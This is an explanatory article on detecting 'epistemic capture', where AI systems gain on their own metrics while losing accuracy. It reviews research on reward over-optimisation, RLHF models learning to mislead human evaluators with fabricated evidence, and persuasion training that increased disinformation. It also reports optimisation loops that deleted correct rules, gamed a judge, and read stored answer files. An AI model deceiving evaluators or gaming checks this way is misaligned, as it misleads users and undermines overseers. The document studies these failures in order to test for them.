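# Detecting epistemic capture in AI-mediated information systems

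## What epistemic capture means and what a test for it must show

Epistemic capture is a suspected fault in systems that use AI to inform people. A system with this fault gets better at what its rules reward while getting worse at something those rules should not affect, most often factual accuracy. The term is new, and writers use it in several senses, some of which don't involve scores or tests.

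An AI-mediated information system is any system in which an AI model selects, ranks, summarises or writes what people read about the world. Examples include a chatbot that answers a question about a vaccine, the machine-written text that a search engine places above its links, and Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk released on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia.

These systems already have a mass audience, at least in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI search summaries, and another tenth were not sure whether they had. Roughly a quarter use chatbots daily, about four in ten use them to look for information, and 13% use them to get news. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts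 overall chatbot use at 49%, up from 33% in 2024, but Pew changed the wording of its question in between, which makes the size of the rise less certain. People who never open a chatbot also encounter AI text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles.

Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots hurt. This is weak evidence that chatbots do inform people, because someone who believes a confidently stated falsehood also feels informed. A test therefore has to check whether the chatbots' answers are accurate.

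### From captured regulators to captured knowledge

The term "capture" comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that has come to serve the industry it ought to police. In the textbook case, the industry stands to gain and influences officials through lobbying and the prospect of well-paid jobs. Cognitive capture can happen without such inducements. Officials who spend their careers talking to bankers may come to think as bankers do, and then make the decisions bankers would make with a clear conscience. Media capture applies the idea to the press, where owners, advertisers or governments bend news outlets to their interests while the outlets still appear independent. *Media capture, academia capture?* (Panievsky, 2026) extends the idea to "public knowledge capture" under rising authoritarianism, which also covers universities.

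AI companies appear in this tradition first as captors. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms through which companies capture AI regulation, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles they annotated by hand. One of the two most common categories was "Discourse & Epistemic Influence", which concerns how the story is framed. Orange Pill Wiki's *Epistemic Capture* describes a more general form, in which concentrated interests shape the categories, metrics and terms through which everyone else understands a policy domain. An online wiki is a weak authority, but this sense follows naturally from the older ones. Influence over metrics is a particular problem for testing, because an operator that decides what counts as a good answer is very unlikely to fail.

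Writers who apply the term to AI systems themselves mean something else again. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, worries about a loop in which AI models learn from records of the human past, then influence what people believe, want and think worth attention. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have to assume that people formed those values at least partly on their own. If AI formed them, alignment becomes circular, a case of "AI aligning with itself". Wihbey calls the result pseudo alignment, and the underlying risk "epistemic capture or lock-in".

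Wihbey gave an everyday example in an interview with Hendrix (*AI and Epistemic Risk*, 2024). A town has lost its newspaper, and someone sets up an AI to write local news from public data. The AI's stories determine which school board meeting people get angry about. People turn up angry, the AI reports on that, and its next stories build on that coverage. Nobody in this example is acting maliciously, and the stories need not contain anything false.

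Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, locates the problem in infrastructure rather than content. He defines "latent capture" as a condition in which a system looks open and diverse but is controlled through the platforms and recommendation systems that make some information easy to reach and some hard. He compares this to owning all the roads, since the owner doesn't need to tell anyone where to go. He illustrates it with a network of two groups whose only strong connection runs through a single node, so that beliefs in both groups drift towards whatever that node lets through. The illustration is helpful, but the paper offers little beyond it. It is an unfinished draft, with only a note that a historical case of latent capture is still needed.

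### Whether capture needs a culprit

In all these uses, epistemic capture means that something has gone wrong with public knowledge while everything looks normal. Only some of them require that someone caused the problem.

Capture in the regulatory and media senses benefits somebody, and usually somebody intended it. Wihbey's loop requires neither a beneficiary nor intent. Hallgren's account includes both kinds of capture. He begins with control, which suggests a controller, but he also holds that latent capture exists wherever all information flows through similar AI systems with similar training data and objectives. Five competing companies could create those conditions by accident.

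Two further works reject bad intent as a requirement. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) concerns institutions whose market position replaces good grounds for trust. For instance, a technology monopoly can lock its users into opaque software, while an open-source project would have to earn their trust with code that anyone can audit. The paper identifies such an advantage "not by malice but by structure". *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that systems can damage institutions even if they are "helpful, harmless, and policy-compliant" in every exchange.

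There is a decent case for a narrower definition. The word "capture" suggests that someone is to blame, so applying it to both a propagandist and a team that tuned its model carelessly risks being unfair to the team. The remedies also differ, because a careless operator may fix the problem once it is pointed out, while a propagandist will not. And if no one benefits, "capture" begins to seem like a dramatic word for a side effect.

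Proof of intent is a poor first requirement for a test, though. An outside tester can see what a system writes, and sometimes what its operator has published, but hardly ever what the operator wanted. A definition that required proof of motive would leave most cases permanently undecided, including serious ones. It seems better to establish first whether the damage happened and whether the operator admitted it, and then to ask who gained. Daniel Carpenter's standard of proof for regulatory capture, which requires evidence of intent, is relevant at that later stage.

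### A working definition

No paper owns a definition of epistemic capture that a tester could apply as it stands. The following is a working definition. Epistemic capture has occurred when

1. the own-policy score rises,
2. protected baselines fall, and
3. the operator has neither declared the fall nor can justify it by the policy's stated purpose.

An invented example shows what the terms mean. A search engine puts an AI summary above its links. Its operator publishes a rule that summaries must be short and must be fair to all sides of a dispute. This is the stated policy: the rules the operator says the system follows. The operator also has a second AI model grade every summary for brevity and balance, and it ships whichever version of the system earns the better grades. The average grade is the own-policy score, which is how well the system does by the measure its operator optimises or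 its policy sets. (Some operators publish one measure and tune on another, such as clicks. A tester then wants both, and the one used for tuning is the one that steers the system.)

The operator ships an update, and the average grade rises from 78 to 90 out of 100. A user then asks whether a court struck down a certain law, which it did by six votes to three. The old summary gave that answer, but the new one states that views on the ruling differ. Similar questions get similar answers, which shows that the system now treats settled facts as disputes. Nobody wrote this rule, but it is part of the operating policy, meaning the rules that the system follows in practice, whatever the operator has stated.

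A protected baseline is a measure that is fixed in advance and outside the operator's control. No legitimate policy change should make it worse unless the operator says so. Suppose a university library keeps 500 factual questions, with documented answers, that the operator has never seen. The system answers 455 correctly before an update and 420 after it, a fall from 91% to 84%.

Let P be the own-policy score, B the baseline, and Δ the change in each from before the update to after it. The tester chooses a margin m beforehand, large enough that ordinary noise will rarely exceed it. The first two conditions are ΔP > 0 and ΔB < −m. In the example, ΔP is 12 points and ΔB is −7. For the third condition, somebody has to read what the operator announced and judge whether it covers what happened.

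Real systems can also depart from their stated policies. Grokipedia accepts suggested corrections from its readers, but *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) reports that the review queue froze around 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggestions were still labelled "in review", none had been resolved in three months, and users had not been told. An article in Lawfare adds that the system had approved or implemented 76.5% of factual edits before the freeze, and that factual corrections made up 97% of all submissions, so spam does not explain the halt. This falls short of capture under the working definition, because nobody has shown that an own-policy score rose or that a protected measure of accuracy fell. But it shows why a tester should not assume that a system follows its published rules.

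Grokipedia also shows how easy it is to pick a bad baseline. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares it with Wikipedia and finds that much of its text is highly derivative, but that it has many more citations to sources that English Wikipedia's editors have rated "generally unreliable" or blacklisted. Because those ratings come from the project Grokipedia was set up to replace, the count partly measures a disagreement between the two projects' sourcing policies. Checking whether the cited pages support the sentences, and whether the sentences are true, would not depend on either project's list.

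The working definition is narrower than the earlier senses it draws on, and it excludes some cases that a reasonable person would call capture. For example, a state encyclopedia might announce that its history articles will follow the ruling party's line and that readers should expect them to differ from foreign scholarship. The fall in accuracy is declared and fits the stated purpose, so condition 3 fails and the case counts as an intended policy change. The change may still be disgraceful, and media scholars would rightly call it capture in their own sense. The definition also excludes a system that was distorted from the start, since there is no earlier and better version to compare it with. Wihbey's loop could defeat the test even when the definition is met. If an AI has shaped what experts believe, and those experts set the baseline, the system and the baseline will move together and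 the test will miss the capture.

The working definition of capture is narrow, but it allows a claim that capture has occurred to be tested and found wrong. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader category, which covers risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Capture as defined here is a small part of that category.

### Reading the two scores together

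Each of the two scores can go up or down, and each of the four resulting combinations has both an innocent interpretation and a worrying one.

| Own-policy score | Protected baseline | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The system improved. | The test questions leaked to the operator, or the damage lies in an area that no baseline covers. |
| Up | Down | The operator declared a trade-off, the answer key went out of date, or the fall is noise. | Epistemic capture. |
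| Down | Up | The operator gave up some of its own score to correct errors. | The system now serves some unstated aim, and accuracy happens not to have suffered yet. |
| Down | Down | An update failed, or a source of information went offline. | The operator is chasing something neither score measures, such as lower costs or more advertising. |

A test for capture should look for the pattern in the second row. Researchers have measured real systems in which the two scores diverged this way. The divergence is a warning sign, but a finding of capture also requires ruling out several more mundane explanations.

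Chance is the easiest to deal with. If we treat the two runs on the library's 500 questions as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so a fall of 7 points is very unlikely to be luck. With 50 questions, the standard error would be over 6 points, and the same fall could easily be luck. Watching many baselines at once makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 unrelated baselines has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

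The answer key may also be wrong. If an appeal court has since restored the law, the library's documented answer is out of date, and a system that fails the question may be correct. Or the drop in accuracy may have a cause outside the policy. For example, a large news archive might have happened to shut out the search engine in the same week as the update. In that case, the update raised the grades, but the loss of the archive lowered accuracy.

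The hardest case is the declared trade-off. Suppose the operator had announced that summaries would no longer state the outcome of cases under appeal, and had warned that they would therefore answer fewer legal questions. Part of the fall in the score would then be an expected result of a deliberate choice. The questions on which the system lost points help show how large that part is. If they are all about pending cases, the announcement explains the whole fall. If the system has also become vague about election dates and the boiling point of water, the announcement explains only some of the damage, and the operator must still account for the rest.

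### Error, drift and Goodhart's law

Capture is easy to confuse with other ways in which a system can be wrong.

Capture involves a change over time, whereas plain error concerns accuracy at one moment. A chatbot that answered 70% of questions correctly both last year and this year is a poor source of information, but nothing in those figures suggests capture. A single wrong answer, however shocking, is even less reason to suspect it.

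Drift is a gradual change that the operator's rules did not cause. For example, the model's knowledge may become outdated, or the websites it draws on may get worse. Drift lowers the baseline, but there is no particular reason to expect the own-policy score to rise, and a comparable system run by another operator will often decline too. Marchal and colleagues use "epistemic drift" differently, to mean a harm that poorly aligned AI agents risk causing.

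Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea closest to epistemic capture. It holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Hallgren describes a very similar problem, which he calls "optimization lock-in", using psychology as his example. University departments became extremely good at producing results that passed the threshold for statistical significance, but many classic findings later failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Passing the threshold was supposed to indicate a real effect, but it became a less reliable sign as careers came to depend on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example in which nobody cheats. Officials who read public comments on a proposed rule have long taken a fluent, well-organised letter as a rough sign that the writer cared. Once everyone writes with AI help, every letter is fluent,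 so fluency no longer shows that the writer cared.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure. In epistemic capture, the own-policy score can remain valid while something it was never meant to measure, such as factual accuracy, gets worse. For example, a search engine might grade its summaries for balance. If the system learns to earn a high grade by adding "some experts disagree" to every summary, the grade no longer tracks balance, as Goodhart's law describes, but accuracy may be unaffected. If the summaries really do become fairer to both sides of real disputes, the grade still works, but accuracy may have dropped 7 points. A tester who checks only whether the grade still tracks balance would miss this drop in accuracy.

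Epistemic capture can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the operator trains 20 candidate versions of its system and ships the one with the highest own-policy score. Suppose also that accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points across the candidates and a correlation of r with the own-policy score. If both are normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the shipped version's accuracy should differ from the average candidate's by r × 4 × 1.87 points. On average, this selection raises accuracy when r is positive and leaves it unchanged when r is zero. When r is −0.3, a weak correlation that nobody would notice without looking for it, each release lowers accuracy by about 2.2 points. If each new batch of candidates starts from the last shipped version, with the same spread and correlation, five releases lower accuracy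 by about 11 points.

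## Cases in which a system's own score rose while accuracy fell

The correlation between a system's grade and its accuracy can change from one release to the next. Early tuning often improves both, and accuracy starts to fall only when the tuning goes further. Machine learning researchers call this over-optimisation and have measured how it develops as tuning continues.

### Why the true score rises and then falls

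Few operators can afford to pay people to grade every answer during training, so they usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The operator then tunes the chatbot to score well with the reward model, using that score as a proxy for what people would have chosen.

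*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training pushes a model increasingly hard against such a proxy. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the humans, and its score counted as the true one. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both scores. The optimisation never used the large model's score directly, so that score worked much like a protected baseline.

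The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To record how far the optimisation had gone, they measured how far the optimised model π had moved from the starting model π₀:

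KL = the average, over answers written by π, of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

d = √KL

The ratio compares how likely the two models are to give the same answer, so d is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the new one gives more of the answers the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers therefore gives a KL of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

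Let R be the true score, set to zero for the starting model. These curves fitted the data:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly it fades. Both can depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. With best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

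With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the true score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 lowers the true score to 1.16, even though the proxy score keeps rising. An operator who sees only the proxy would count the extra sampling as progress. Gao and colleagues settled on the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

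Noise in the proxy explains why the true score lags behind it. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true score and the noise have equal variance. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the true score by half a point, on average, for each point gained on the proxy, because the other half of the gain is noise. More noise would shrink the gain in the true score but never make it negative, so noise of this kind cannot make the true score fall on average.

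According to Gao and colleagues, the fall occurs mainly because optimisation leads the model to write answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself. That works until the answers become longer than any in the data, after which the reward model gives higher scores for padding.

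Because of this shape, a clean test for capture in one version is weak evidence about the next. A baseline can rise after the first update, hold steady after the second and fall after the third, even if the operator's rules never change. The curve is flat near its peak, so the last test before the decline looks reassuring.

Using a larger language model did not help much. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Larger reward models and more data did help. Penalising distance from the starting model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn against using distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from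 the starting model for the same gain.

### What later work confirms and limits

Some newer methods tune the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern of over-optimisation in these methods. The paper used as its true score how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning curve fitted this score with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting the training for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

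*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, with M preference comparisons and an operator-set maximum KL of K, the true score can rise by at most roughly √(2 × min(K, log M)) standard deviations. (The full bound has another term for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another.) The preference data limits the gain because each comparison carries information only about the two answers in it. M comparisons can therefore guide a choice among at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

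The experiment took the true score from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true score that each proxy could reach. If M is the number of comparisons, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak for the smallest proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, which leaves the exact form open, but returns diminish quickly under either logarithmic formula. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. An operator who plans to tune much harder therefore cannot expect moderately more feedback to make that safe.

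In all three works, the "true" score came from another model. Gao and colleagues note that this setup leaves out cases where human labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they want. In those cases, the labellers' choices are also a flawed proxy, which a chatbot could learn to exploit.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

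The researchers tuned the models with RLHF and had people judge output from before and after the tuning. For the reading task, they hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, they recruited 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. The judges didn't know which version had produced the output, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

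The study used two reward models for the reading task: a task-specific one trained on careful human judgements of similar answers, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots and vote. For programs, the reward was based on passing the two easiest tests, which a pilot study had shown to be close to how people check code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
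|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the errors were. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about a choice between two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

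Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the tuned model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every set-up, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, so the training procedure evidently worked and the fault lay in what it had been rewarding.

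The tuned models' mistakes were more convincing. Both the original and tuned models invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the tuned model produced plausible statistics. The tuned model's incorrect programs were harder to read and still passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one pair of incorrect programs, the tuned model's passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original's passed 58.3%, yet the original's was easier to catch. A detector that had been almost perfect at spotting a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the tuned models.

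The models are now old and had about 7 billion parameters, and the panel had only ten students, so the sizes of these effects are a poor guide to current systems. The choice of baseline is a more lasting problem. A protected test of accuracy would have stayed flat throughout, while people became worse at noticing errors. A tester would find that decline only by measuring how well people notice errors.

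### Winning customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign messages for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. False statements became more common, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

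GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two competing messages and chose one. Training then reinforced the message that the majority preferred. A variant called text feedback also trained the model to predict the reasons that audience members gave. On 1,024 new items per task, El and Zou measured the trained model's excess win rate, which is its win rate against the untrained version minus 50 percentage points. They also had GPT-4o compare each message with the original product description, biography or article and look for harmful content.

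In the text feedback results, the false claims were misrepresentations of the product in sales and what El and Zou called disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Excess win rate | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
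| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. The harm rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which won more readers and contained less disinformation under both methods.

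The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes for Llama with a rise in disinformation for Qwen. The percentages are also relative. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% of messages to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand.

Some of these changes may be luck. If each rate rests on one message for each of the 1,024 items, and the two versions are treated as independent samples, Qwen's rise on social media is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to luck. The two rises in elections are each less than one and a half standard errors, and the two in sales are each less than one. Llama's improvement on social media, at about two standard errors, is better supported than any of those four rises. El and Zou averaged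 three runs of the checker, which reduces random variation in the checking but not in what the model wrote. Many comparisons point the same way, which is still some evidence of a general tendency, but they share baselines and so are not 18 independent confirmations.

El and Zou compared the simulated audience with people in one setting, where it was a reasonable stand-in. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result, so the own-policy score in that setting reflected human preferences. Human reviewers also validated GPT-4o's checks.

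### A stable average and a vanishing rare case

A system can also lose an ability that its average score hardly depends on. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) describes a very small experiment designed to isolate this effect. An agent sees one of two signals, works through a distracting delay, and must then pick the action that matches the signal. Its input is then identical in both cases, so it has to remember which signal it saw.

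Galozy first trained agents with both signals equally common, until they chose very differently after each signal. Galozy then continued training with one signal appearing 98% of the time. The reward in the common case stayed near its maximum, but performance fell when Galozy reversed the frequencies.

The paper tracks the loss with a behavioural distance, which sums the differences between the agent's action probabilities after one signal and after the other. It runs from 0, when the agent ignores the signal, to 2, when the two signals never lead to the same action. The distance was above 1.90 after the first phase of training. After the phase with the 98% imbalance, the average over 10 runs was 1.369. An imbalance of 60% left it at 1.939.

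These distances limit the agent's accuracy. If the agent always acts correctly after the common signal, its accuracy after the rare one can be at most half the distance. That ceiling drops from about 95% to 68%. But the rare signal appears in only 2% of trials, so a 27-point fall lowers overall accuracy by just over half a point, which few operators would investigate.

Galozy also proves that training shrinks the distinction whenever the rare case makes up less than k/(k + L) of the training. Here k is the least strength with which the common case pulls towards erasing the distinction, and L is the most that the rare case can pull back. If L is nine times k, for example, the distinction shrinks when the rare case makes up less than 10% of the training. A larger memory did not prevent this. Agents with 32, 64 and 128 memory units all ended with distances of about 1.3 to 1.4, although the results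 varied a lot between runs.

A search engine could fail in the same way. If 98% of the laws that users ask about are still in force, a system that started answering "in force" every time would be right 98% of the time. A baseline of 500 questions drawn from ordinary traffic would contain about 10 on repealed laws, so getting all of them wrong would lower the score by only 2 percentage points. Galozy's agent is far simpler than a chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in chatbots, but it is a good reason to score rare cases separately.

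### A loop that deleted correct rules

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes something similar in working software. Wahi spent months running loops in which AI systems rewrote their own instructions. In a typical loop, one model reviews contracts, a judge model grades the reviews, and another model rewrites the reviewer's instructions to raise the grade.

In one loop, the software that converted human reviewers' comments into an answer key had a bug. It marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the human had written that the contract broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The AI reviewer correctly flagged this, but the judge model graded the flag as a false alarm because it used the faulty key. To correct this supposed error, the loop deleted the tax rules from the AI reviewer's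 instructions, and agreement with the key improved.

The judge model made no mistake of its own, so a better judge would have changed nothing. Anyone who looked only at the grades would have missed the damage, because the grades came from the faulty key. Someone had to read the contract or the deleted rules to find it.

Wahi gives no before-and-after figures for the tax clauses, but does for other loops in the paper. In one, the share of explanations that passed the judge model rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the optimiser added a standard preamble full of the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the reviewer's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change. In another, the reviewer got a perfect score on 47 cases by opening stored files that contained the answers. Without access to those files, it scored 68.1%.

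One case involved a judge model that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, the judge's output became unreadable, and the surrounding program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's original scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

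Optimisation did not always go wrong. On Wahi's largest set, of 100 contracts, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 on the 19 cases kept out of it. The similar gains suggest real improvement, though 19 cases make a small test. The paper is good evidence that these failures happen, but it is one engineer's report on their own systems, with small test sets and mostly single runs, so it is a poor guide to how often they happen.

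### Which cases meet the working definition

Most of these cases are ordinary proxy failures of the kind Goodhart's law describes. The added preamble, the stored answers and the empty rubric all raised a score without improving what it was supposed to measure. The over-optimisation curves are also proxy failures, although past the peak they formally meet the first two conditions for capture, a rising own-policy score and a falling protected baseline. The small reward model was meant only to predict the large one, and it stopped doing so. Counting that as capture would make the term redundant with "over-optimisation".

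The experiment by Wen and colleagues does not meet the second condition if the baseline is correctness, because correctness stayed roughly level. It would meet it if the tester had chosen a different baseline in advance, such as the share of wrong answers that readers catch. That baseline is easy to defend, since no legitimate policy aims to make errors harder to see. But a tester who chooses it after seeing the results has only a hypothesis and needs a new test to confirm it.

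Galozy's agents do not meet the first condition, because their score in the common case held steady. This is a weakness in the definition, since a system already close to its maximum score has little room to rise but can still lose accuracy in the rare case. A tester who finds this should report the damage even though the label does not apply.

Qwen's social media posts best match this pattern. After training, the audience chose them more often, but disinformation almost tripled. Qwen had been told to write truthful posts, so no stated purpose could justify the fall in accuracy. This was a simulation, though, and nobody deployed the model or announced anything to real readers. Llama became both more popular and more accurate under the same training, so competing for an audience does not always reduce accuracy.

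The deleted tax rules also come close to meeting the working definition of capture. The score rose, the reviewer lost rules it needed, and no policy called for their removal. But no baseline was measured, so nobody can say how far accuracy fell or whether the drop exceeded a margin set in advance. If those measurements existed, the case would count as capture even though the cause was a clerical bug, because the definition does not require a culprit. The remedy would be to correct the answer key and restore the rules.

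None of these cases has a captor in the older sense of someone who gains from the damage and steers towards it. The simulated sellers, candidates and influencers come closest, because their real counterparts would gain sales, votes and attention while the false claims harmed the public. Even they asked only to win, not for false claims, although the two came together for Qwen on social media.

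## Recording the intended policy and choosing protected baselines before a change

Wahi's deleted tax rules would have been easier to classify if there had been a change record. This is a dated document, written before a change, that lists what the change should affect, by how much, and what it should not affect.

The date of the record matters as much as its contents. Take the search engine that began to describe a settled court ruling as disputed. If its operator published nothing beforehand, it can reply that it wanted more caution on legal questions, and no outsider can show otherwise. The operator may even believe this, since people easily find reasons for a result they already have. Testers who watch many baselines and see only one fall are similarly tempted to find reasons why that one matters. Recording the policy and the protected baselines in advance holds both the operator and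 the testers to what they chose before they saw the result.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a precedent from medical regulation. Under US Food and Drug Administration guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, a company files a Predetermined Change Control Plan that sets out the modifications it expects to make and how it will validate and assess them. Someone testing a chatbot from outside usually can't count on such a filing, and may have to record the intended policy from the operator's public announcement.

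### A record for an invented change

Suppose an answer engine replies to news questions with a short text and links to its sources. Its operator decides that it may cite only news outlets that publish their corrections. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and versions | Written on 1 March for the release on 15 March. Compares version 41 with version 42. |
| Old rule | Cite any news site that the search index rates as relevant. |
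| New rule | Cite only news outlets with a public corrections page. |
| Purpose | Readers can find out whether an outlet later corrected a story. |
| Own-policy score | Share of news citations that meet the new rule: 71% now, at least 97% expected. |
| Target items | 300 questions on which version 41 cites an outlet that the new rule bars. Version 42 should cite a permitted outlet, or give no answer, on at least 270. |
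| Declared cost | Unanswered questions about local news rise from 6% to at most 15%. |
| Protected baseline | 1,000 questions that public records settle: 91% correct, 6% false and 3% unanswered now. Correct answers may fall, and false ones rise, by at most 3 points. |
| Other changes in the release | None. The model, its instructions and the search index stay the same. |
| Scoring | A university library runs both versions on 16 March and again on 15 June. |
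| Rollback | Version 41 stays available until 30 June. |
| Custody | The library holds a copy. Any amendment carries its own date and leaves the original readable. |

The declared drawback is the entry most likely to cause an argument later. Many small local outlets have no corrections page, so the operator expects the new rule to leave more questions about local news unanswered, and accepts this. It has not accepted more false answers, so if false answers on the protected questions rise from 6% to 11%, the operator cannot describe the increase as a drawback it had agreed to.

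Predictions should include numbers, because a warning that quality "may vary in some areas" rules out nothing. An operator could still protect itself by declaring a possible loss of 30 points on everything, but publishing the record should discourage this, because customers can read it too.

The entry on other changes is easy to forget. If the operator also replaces the model on 15 March, nobody will know whether the rule or the new model lowered accuracy.

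### Sorting the questions

Target items are questions whose answers the new policy is meant to change, and protected items are questions whose correct answers no policy change should alter. To sort the questions, the tester writes down what the old and new rules require of each answer. A question is a target item if the requirements differ, and a protected item if they agree and something outside the system determines the correct answer. The tester reports the remaining questions separately and does not score them as right or wrong.

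A single question can test both something the change should alter and something it should preserve. For example, when asked how many seats the Greens hold on a town council, version 41 answers "four" and cites a local blog with no corrections page. The new rule requires a different citation or no answer, so the citation is a target, while the number is protected. If version 42 answers "three" and cites a national newspaper, it has followed the rule but got the fact wrong. A tester who checked only the citation would record a success.

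Sorting by topic is also a mistake, because an operator that declares "politics" the target of a change excuses false vote counts and wrong election dates in advance. Two people should sort the questions independently, before either sees any output from the new version, and put the questions they disagree about in the third pile. Deciding how many questions to use and how to keep them from the operator is part of designing held-out tests.

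### Testing where old behaviour and new rule disagree

If the old version already answers a question as the new rule requires, that question cannot show whether the rule took effect. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) therefore tested whether a model follows a new content-moderation rule by using only cases where the model's earlier decisions conflict with the rule. They call these cases the "divergence zone".

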